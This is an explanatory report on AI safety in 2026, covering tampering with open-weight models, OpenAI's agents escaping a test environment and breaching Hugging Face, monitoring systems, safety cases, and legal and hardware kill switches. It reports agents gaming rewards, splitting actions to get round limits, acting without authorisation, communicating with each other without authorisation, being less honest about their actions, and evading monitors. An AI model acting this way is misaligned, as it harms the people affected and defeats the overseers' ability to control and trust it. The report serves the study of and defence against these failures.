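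For each pair of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging. An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The team counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. Without that limit, the search could have selected a model that complied with every request but had very little general knowledge left. In one case, an attack without the limit cut a model's general knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

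For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective method was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It averaged 0.84 and came first on 14 of the 21 models. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker would gain little from adding the jailbreak. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar or higher scores, which suggests that size alone doesn't make a model more resistant.

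The differences between model families were smaller and inconsistent. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the versions with further training after pretraining were usually a little harder to corrupt than the base versions. The reverse was true for Meta's Llama models, apparently because the further training made their harmful answers better written.

Five of the 21 models came with special defences, and most of these made little difference. The model with TAR did best: its worst score was 0.12 lower than the same model's without it. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

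Defences worked better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. One defence, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 once it had been tuned against that attack. Such a defence could be useful against carelessness, such as a company fine-tuning on customer messages without noticing that a few are abusive, but it would not stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguard.

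TamperBench measures whether a model keeps refusing, so it doesn't test the lack of knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues built into theirs. It also covers only the attacks its makers included. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reported that TAR and another defence against harmful fine-tuning could fail against simpler, well-known attacks that neither was designed to stop.

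### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

If a determined user can remove a model's refusals, tests of the model as released are weak evidence of what that user could do with it. Casper and colleagues read the published documentation for ten of the most downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned screening training data for safety, though in some cases this meant only the data used after pretraining. None of the documentation mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its model, gpt-oss, as an attacker would before releasing it. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, and the survey doesn't cover later models.

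OpenAI ran the tests because it could not add protections or revoke access after release, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed a skilled attacker who had good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

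Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without noticeably harming its other abilities. The team then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology (with web browsing) and in hacking. The released model had scored zero on one set of long written questions about biological risks because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than human experts. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training for that task.

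Overall, the altered model did slightly worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal safety group concluded from the results that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the altered model on most of the biology tests. The team had not fine-tuned those models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

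OpenAI therefore released gpt-oss on the grounds that the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous. This argument did not depend on the refusals holding, and OpenAI's own tests had shown that they wouldn't. It is a sounder basis for release than trusting the refusals, but it gets weaker as models improve. Comparing each release with existing open models also lets small increases add up. If each release may score three points higher than the best open model before it, ten releases can add 30 points without any one of them looking like a big step.

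The tests also gave a less encouraging result for data filtering. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

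This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. Halving a dataset leaves a model with many chances to learn the same facts, while O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their word list flagged. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways. But the OpenAI result means that a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is of little use unless the developer also reports how much it removed and a test of what the model still knows.

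### A release that nobody can take back

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had millions of dollars to add new skills to a model, but most tampering costs far less. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Removing refusals from a model that already has the skills is cheap, and people share the altered models, so others need not repeat the work. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

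Open release also has benefits. Researchers can study a model's internals, which they can't do through a chat window, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent teams do safety research on a model nearly as advanced as the best. Users can scan a downloaded model for triggers, adapt it to a language or trade that its developer ignored, and keep private data on their own machines. Casper and colleagues add that open models spread power over AI among more people, and want a future with both open and closed models.

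Some benefits of open models exist because nobody can recall them. When Fable 5 went offline, a hospital with its own copy of an open model could have kept using that model. But a developer can't protect the hospital from losing access without also protecting someone who uses the model to make abuse images.

The case for openness is therefore strongest for models that would do limited harm with every safeguard removed. OpenAI tried to determine whether gpt-oss was such a model. The case is weakest for a model like Fable 5, whose public version depended on classifiers. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If the same lag holds for hacking, an open model that can hack as well as Fable 5 would appear between December 2026 and June 2027.

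A developer who is unsure about publishing a model's weights can release the model in stages, starting with a small group of testers or a hosted service. Hosting alone only shows how people misuse a model they can't alter, so it would help to let some of them fine-tune it too. If the results are bad, the developer can still keep the weights private. Once the weights are published, the developer can only warn the people who have downloaded them.

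## OpenAI's agents in 2026: keeping trained behaviour within set limits

People strip the refusals from open-weight models on purpose, but a developer's own training can also push a model past its limits by accident. This happened to OpenAI several times in 2026. OpenAI ran the models on computers it controlled, so it could stop them, retrain them and decide when to restart them.

### How training can reward an unforeseen route

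Suppose a company trains an agent to get suppliers' invoices paid by Friday, and forbids it to approve any payment above £10,000 without a manager's consent. A bill arrives for £24,000 and the manager is hard to reach, so the agent makes three payments of £8,000. Each payment is within the limit, but together they have the same effect as the payment the company forbade. The company can add a rule against splitting payments, but it is unlikely to think of every other way around the limit.

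RL can teach this habit if the score depends only on whether the invoice gets paid. Suppose the intended route, finding the manager in time, works 10% of the time, while splitting the payment always works. At first the agent splits the payment in only 2% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed by splitting and 98 by the intended route, so splitting makes up 17% of the successes. If training makes the agent copy its successful attempts, splitting rises from 2% of attempts to 17% after one round, 67% after two and 95% after three. Real RL algorithms usually change a model more gradually, but they also make splitting more common. If the intended route never works, all the successes come from splitting.

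Long tasks add to the problem. If actions are independent, an agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of trying a forbidden route at each action has about a 2% chance of trying one in a 20-action task and an 86% chance in a 2,000-action task. When an agent is scored only at the end of a task, the score reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including any forbidden ones.

OpenAI found this pattern in its own training records. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, some training tasks were set up incorrectly, so the intended method didn't work, but models that got the result by breaking the limits set for them were still rewarded. This behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July breach described below. This fits the mechanism, though a firmer test would be to train a second copy without those rewards and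 compare the two.

### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model the company trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took actions its users had not authorised, and OpenAI paused access to it.

OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour, so the team turned the failures it had seen into new tests. The team also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Training them to remember better made them follow their instructions for longer.

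OpenAI's older controls mostly checked one action at a time. In the invoice example, each payment of £8,000 would pass such a check. The company therefore built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alert was a false alarm.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than the old ones, and the company judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then reopened limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. The replay was a reasonable condition for restarting, but it was fairly easy to meet because the situations came from the same failures that had guided the repair. The post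 does not include a detection rate, and a model does not always repeat its original behaviour when a situation is replayed.

### What OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff linked the break-in to their agents on 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model.

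OpenAI disabled the evaluation and, by 23 July, had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away the weights. Staff later found one more version in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first alert, which shows that even a developer that holds every copy of a model needs to know where they all are.

The company also paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one by one, restarting each when it met new isolation rules and giving priority to safety research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also cautious because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit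 unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI held its largest planned RL run for longer so that it could first use smaller training jobs to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Alignment here means that a model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Neither post gives a score that the smaller jobs had to reach, so outsiders don't know how much evidence OpenAI wanted.

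Slow communication contributed to the breach. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. One team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a first security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI has since started writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

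### Watching the agents at work

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but they did not cover the evaluations that led to the breach. The company now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools.

As in Anthropic's filters, small classifiers first check the model's activations at every token, and suspicious cases go on to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first detection, even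 if OpenAI meets both targets. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time under the new rules. But the claim is about a failure OpenAI had already investigated, and the company had used the findings to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour.

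According to the same post, agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a new test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its technical report. If the result holds up, much of the danger came from running capable agents without protections that customers' agents already had. It also means a company can't assume an internal test is safer than a public release, since the company may switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

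Outside confirmation of OpenAI's report is limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but they did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

### Retraining against failures already seen

OpenAI's investigators identified four patterns behind the breach: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents taking on one another's goals. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

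An agent that can't complete a task honestly needs an acceptable way to finish. OpenAI is therefore extending its use of graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their original permissions during long jobs.

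A simple calculation shows when this sort of grading should work. Give an agent 1 point for success and *s* points for stopping safely, and subtract a penalty *λ* when the grader catches a forbidden route. If the grader catches it with probability *d*, the forbidden route earns 1 − *dλ* on average. Stopping pays better when

*s* > 1 − *dλ*.

With *s* = 0.3 and *λ* = 2, the grader needs to catch just over 35% of violations. A grader for a known failure can probably do that. For a route that nobody has thought of, *d* may be close to zero, and training will keep rewarding that route however large the penalty is.

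OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that the company corrected the known failure. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the breach and added targets that an agent could attack instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions.

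These differences are large, but *Path to Astra* doesn't report how many tests produced each zero. Even with no attempts in 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The first test was also modelled on the breach, and the simulation may have been recognisable as a test.

Anthropic reported a similar success in August 2026. In its study, automated researchers (AI agents that do research work) mitigated all ten of the failures they were given. This is evidence that trained behaviour can be corrected, and it suggests that some of that work can be automated. But ten is a small sample, and if the true success rate on such failures were 74%, ten out of ten would still happen about 5% of the time. Mitigating a failure may also leave some of it in place. And the researchers were told which failures to fix, whereas OpenAI's tests missed the long-running model's failures,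 which were found only once people used it.

### The September pause and the withdrawn model

In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its strengthened research environments. They found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company found no easy way for agents to get online without being detected by its monitors.

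That standard allows for an escape that is difficult, or one the monitors would notice. It is probably realistic, because no amount of testing can prove that complex software has no flaws left. But it makes the decision to restart depend heavily on the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

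OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, because the model was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to act without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described the results as a regression in two areas. The company hopes to apply further RL to the same base model and use it for later GPT-6 models. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in the September pause.

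The decision is good evidence that tests for staying within authorised scope can stop a release, even when a company has commercial reasons to go ahead. But corrections to a model's behaviour may not last. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and singled out how reliably it stayed within its authorised scope. Later that month, the next version did worse on much the same behaviour. A good score therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and a developer has to repeat the tests after every substantial round of training.

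OpenAI could catch this regression because it knew what to look for. The long-running model's failures came to light only because people were using it under supervision, and OpenAI gives the same reason for starting with limited access. Limited use finds unforeseen failures better than any fixed set of tests, but someone still has to notice the failure before it does serious damage.

### A safety case before a training run

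Tests before release come too late for a model that can do damage during training. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before the largest training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

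A safety case differs from a list of test results because it has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. For a large RL run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside its training environment. The developer could support it with three narrower claims:

- The model is unlikely to try to leave, as shown by its behaviour in smaller runs.
- If it tries, the environment will probably hold, as shown by attacks from other agents.
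- If the environment fails, monitors will alert staff in time, as shown by replays and staged incidents.

A reviewer can then challenge each step. Suppose the developer estimates a 10% chance that the model tries to leave, a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds and a 10% chance that the monitors miss a successful attempt. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% risk of an undetected escape, or one in 2,000. This assumes that successful attempts are no harder to notice than failed ones. If the skills that let a model escape also help it avoid detection, the monitors might miss every successful escape, and the risk would be 0.5%, ten times higher. A written argument should make that assumption visible, which separate test scores would not.

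The hardest part is that the model doesn't exist yet. Evidence from smaller runs and earlier models is little help in predicting a skill that appears halfway through the new run. Agents that test the environment are also only as capable as the company's existing models. A good case would therefore set conditions for stopping, such as a jump in hacking ability beyond what the safety tests covered, and the developer would have to keep testing during the run. OpenAI promises thresholds of this kind in its technical report, with separate levels for immediate containment, correction during training and correction before the next run.

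Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would put the company far ahead of current practice. Much depends on who judges the argument, because a developer that writes and approves its own argument has an obvious incentive to find it convincing.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company's safety advisers may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it does not yet rely on alignment to prevent harm at that stage. On 18 November, the company was still holding back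 GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

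OpenAI wants to base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. They also do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore become much better at long tasks, and at finding unforeseen ways to complete them, without reaching the next perplexity level.

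## Kill switches in law and in hardware

OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would stop a company that ignored the limits. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give part of that power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems and let the department order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

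Anadolu Agency explains that the department would have no direct access to companies' servers, so each company would have to carry out the order itself.

### What the bill requires

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent 10,000 chips for about seven months. The bill covers a company only if it runs such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The department would update the definitions every year.

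The revenue test could leave out new models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate system, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027. The department might avoid this by treating all versions of Claude as one system, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing answers, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, which would be due 90 days after the bill became law, the department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

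The company would have 15 days to report any "covered incident" it became aware of. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
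- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires actual harm. The last could include fairly ordinary failures, such as a coding agent that changes the test settings so that a faulty program passes. If this happened in one session per million, a company running ten million agent sessions a day would have ten incidents a day to report.

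Once the department determines that a covered incident has occurred, it may order the company to take any of the four actions, in proportion to the danger. It must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must then warn users where practicable, confirm that it has obeyed, and keep the model's weights and operating records, so "shutting down" a model means ceasing to run it, not deleting it. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

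The penalty is up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, fines would use up the smallest covered company's $500 million in 25 days. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system, or about $20 million a day, would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. For the largest companies, the threat of a court order may matter more, and the bill lets the department refer violations to the attorney general to seek one.

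Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be part of the House majority's leadership.

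### Would it have covered the incidents behind it?

The sponsors of the kill switch bill claim that it addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the government's suspension of Fable 5 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). However, the bill's emergency power may not have applied to either event.

The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the more advanced of the two models involved.

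The department could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's computers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a test. A court might take months to decide. Congress could avoid the dispute by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment.

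The Fable 5 case fits no better, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, and nobody has reported deaths or large losses from it. The bill requires an incident to have occurred before an emergency order can be issued. One supporter quoted in the press release describes a broader power, saying the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, but the text mentions credible risk in the part about what companies must be able to do.

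A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would better address dangers that arise before release. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover internal models, but officials would have to judge a danger before it happened, which makes mistakes and abuse more likely.

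### The sponsors' case and the critics'

Lieu and Moran argue that no law requires the developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. Their best argument is that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export order in effect cut off every user, whereas the bill offers narrower measures, an appeal and a report to Congress. But the bill doesn't stop officials from using export law again.

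Critics worry that officials could use the power for other purposes. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls a government kill switch over a communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it. People also get information from chatbots, so an order to restrict one could affect what they can read. Requiring a covered incident limits this risk, but some of the definitions are loose enough to give officials wide discretion. The company would also have to obey before a court reviewed the evidence.

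Thierer also worries that companies may treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety. This concern has some basis in the bill, which does not itself require companies to practise a shutdown. A company could discover during an emergency that its plan doesn't work. OpenAI found another copy of a model in use several days after it thought it had shut down the whole family, and a rehearsal might have revealed that sooner. The department could require rehearsals in its rules.

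*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, calls the shutdown switch the bill would require a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was an American encryption chip from 1993 with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The comparison is weak for a hosted model because its provider can already turn it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The bill would therefore add a legal power more than a new technical weakness. But an intruder who took over the shutdown controls could cut off every customer at once, and the damage would grow as banks and power companies came to rely on the same few models.

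The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have a stop button or something similar so that the person overseeing them can halt them safely. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law delayed it to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July.

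### What a shutdown can reach

To shut down a hosted model, its provider has to stop it on every computer where it runs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that there is "no single plug to pull", because a powerful system runs on many computers. The provider therefore needs an accurate list of those computers and a way to stop them that the model can't interfere with.

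A kill switch also can't help against an attack that nobody notices. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 purpose-built simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic's figure of 50% caught must therefore count every attack that the monitoring caught at least once. It caught the other 12 between one and nine times, so its average chance of catching an attack on a single run was between 23% and 47%. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic may have improved its monitoring since.

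Stopping the provider's copy of a model does not stop copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. The bill treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as loss of control, which makes sense because a model that copied itself to someone else's computer would be out of its provider's reach. But by the time the provider confirmed the copying, the order it received might cover only the copies it still controlled.

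An agent's effects can also continue after the agent stops. Shutting down the agent in the earlier invoice example would not recover the £24,000 it had paid, and a program it had installed on another company's server would keep running. OpenAI's alert targets allow about an hour between detecting a problem and pausing the work, and an agent that takes one action every five seconds can take about 720 actions in that time.

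Shutting down an agent can itself cause harm. An agent moving a hospital's records to a new system might have deleted some of the old copies before checking the new ones, so an abrupt stop could leave the records incomplete. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but the agent's operator would have to prepare those backups in advance.

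Cutting off an agent's access is sometimes better than stopping the model. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In the invoice example, the bank would reject further payments even if a copy of the agent were still running elsewhere. MuleSoft says the shutdown holds when an agent tries to evade it, but that can only be true for services that check credentials MuleSoft controls. A password the agent had stolen from another company would still work.

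### Chips that need a licence to run

All these controls work only if someone who runs the model is willing to stop it. Some researchers want to put the control in the chips instead. A model can't run without chips, no matter who holds its weights, and only a few countries take part in making the most advanced ones.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a design in which each data-centre chip has a security module. The module checks whether the chip's built-in software is valid and up to date. It can also require an operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. The regulator could digitally sign each licence so that the chip's owner could not forge one.

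An ordinary off switch works only if a message reaches it, so the owner can defeat it by disconnecting the chip from the network. A licensed chip stops if a renewal message doesn't arrive, so an owner who disconnects it can use it only until the license expires.

A shorter licence lets a regulator stop a chip sooner, but gives renewal more chances to fail. With a 30-day licence, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it, which is too slow for an agent that is already breaking into computers. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails by accident. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, daily renewal would stop about one chip a day, while monthly renewal would stop about one a month. An attack on the renewal service could stop all 10,000 chips.

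CNAS designed the system mainly to enforce export rules, and it suits that purpose better than emergencies. If a smuggler takes chips to a forbidden country, the regulator can let the chips' licences lapse. To stop a rogue model this way, the regulator would need to know which chips were running the model, and stopping those chips would also halt any other work they were doing.

Many of the parts for a hardware kill switch already exist. iPhones use similar hardware to block unauthorised software, and Google uses it to check that chips in its data centres are still secure. But CNAS warns that commercial versions usually can't withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to make the security strong enough. As a first step, it suggests chips that show signs of tampering, which would help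 where inspectors could visit. Chips that resist tampering altogether would reduce the need for such visits.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each checking for current authorisation. An attacker with physical access would then have to disable many blocks instead of one. This should help against someone who damages or bypasses blocks individually, but much less against a flaw in their shared design, since the same attack might work on every block.

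Chip controls also need the trust of governments that don't trust one another. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what rival states could do if they doubted the monitoring built into each other's chips. As a last resort, they could turn the chips off or unplug them and let foreign inspectors check. This is easy to verify, but the states would lose the benefits of every harmless model running on those chips.

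### The Princeton design

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, describes a kill switch for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. A trusted monitor outside the GPU watches for trouble and sends a 64-byte message to disable or slow the chip. The switch reacts within microseconds of the message arriving.

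The message has to pass two checks. The monitor and the chip share a secret key, which the monitor uses to encrypt the message and add an authentication tag. A small circuit in the chip checks the tag using its own copy of the key. The tag has 128 bits, so a random guess has about a one in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. The circuit also keeps a counter, which it uses to reject any message the chip has already used, so an attacker can't record a genuine message and send it again, even though its tag would still be correct.

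Claude's refusal test string had neither protection, which is why anyone who copied it could stop the model as often as they liked.

The circuit reads the message from the data that the GPU writes to memory, at a point that isn't visible to the operating system or the running model. Its main advantage over a shutdown program on the same machine is that it has no software interface, so a model that gained full control of the computer's software couldn't reconfigure or delete it.

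Forzani wrote the circuit in the code engineers use to design chips and added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In both, it accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched the chip's state correctly. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds on a chip running at one billion cycles per second. The security circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

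These results show that the logic works and should add little overhead. But they don't come from a manufactured chip, and they don't show how well the stored key is protected against an attacker who opens the chip. If all chips shared a key, an attacker who extracted it from one could send valid messages to all of them. Giving each chip its own key would prevent this, but the monitor would then have to store and protect a key for every chip. The thesis also assumes that the monitor can be trusted, so it doesn't address attacks that no monitor notices.

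The message also has to reach the chip, and someone who controls the computer might try to block it. Unlike a licensed chip, this one keeps running if the message never arrives. Forzani tested a way of hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences, which the GPU would decode by running a language model on them. The sentences would then act as a secret trigger, much like the one in an attacker's backdoor, except that the hidden rule would be in the hardware. But a check of how predictable the text was could pick out the sentences, and the decoding looked different from the GPU's normal work. An adversary who knew what to look for could therefore find the message and perhaps remove it before it took effect.

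### Nvidia, China and the argument over backdoors

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025. In a post with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", the company argued that such a switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could use.

On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

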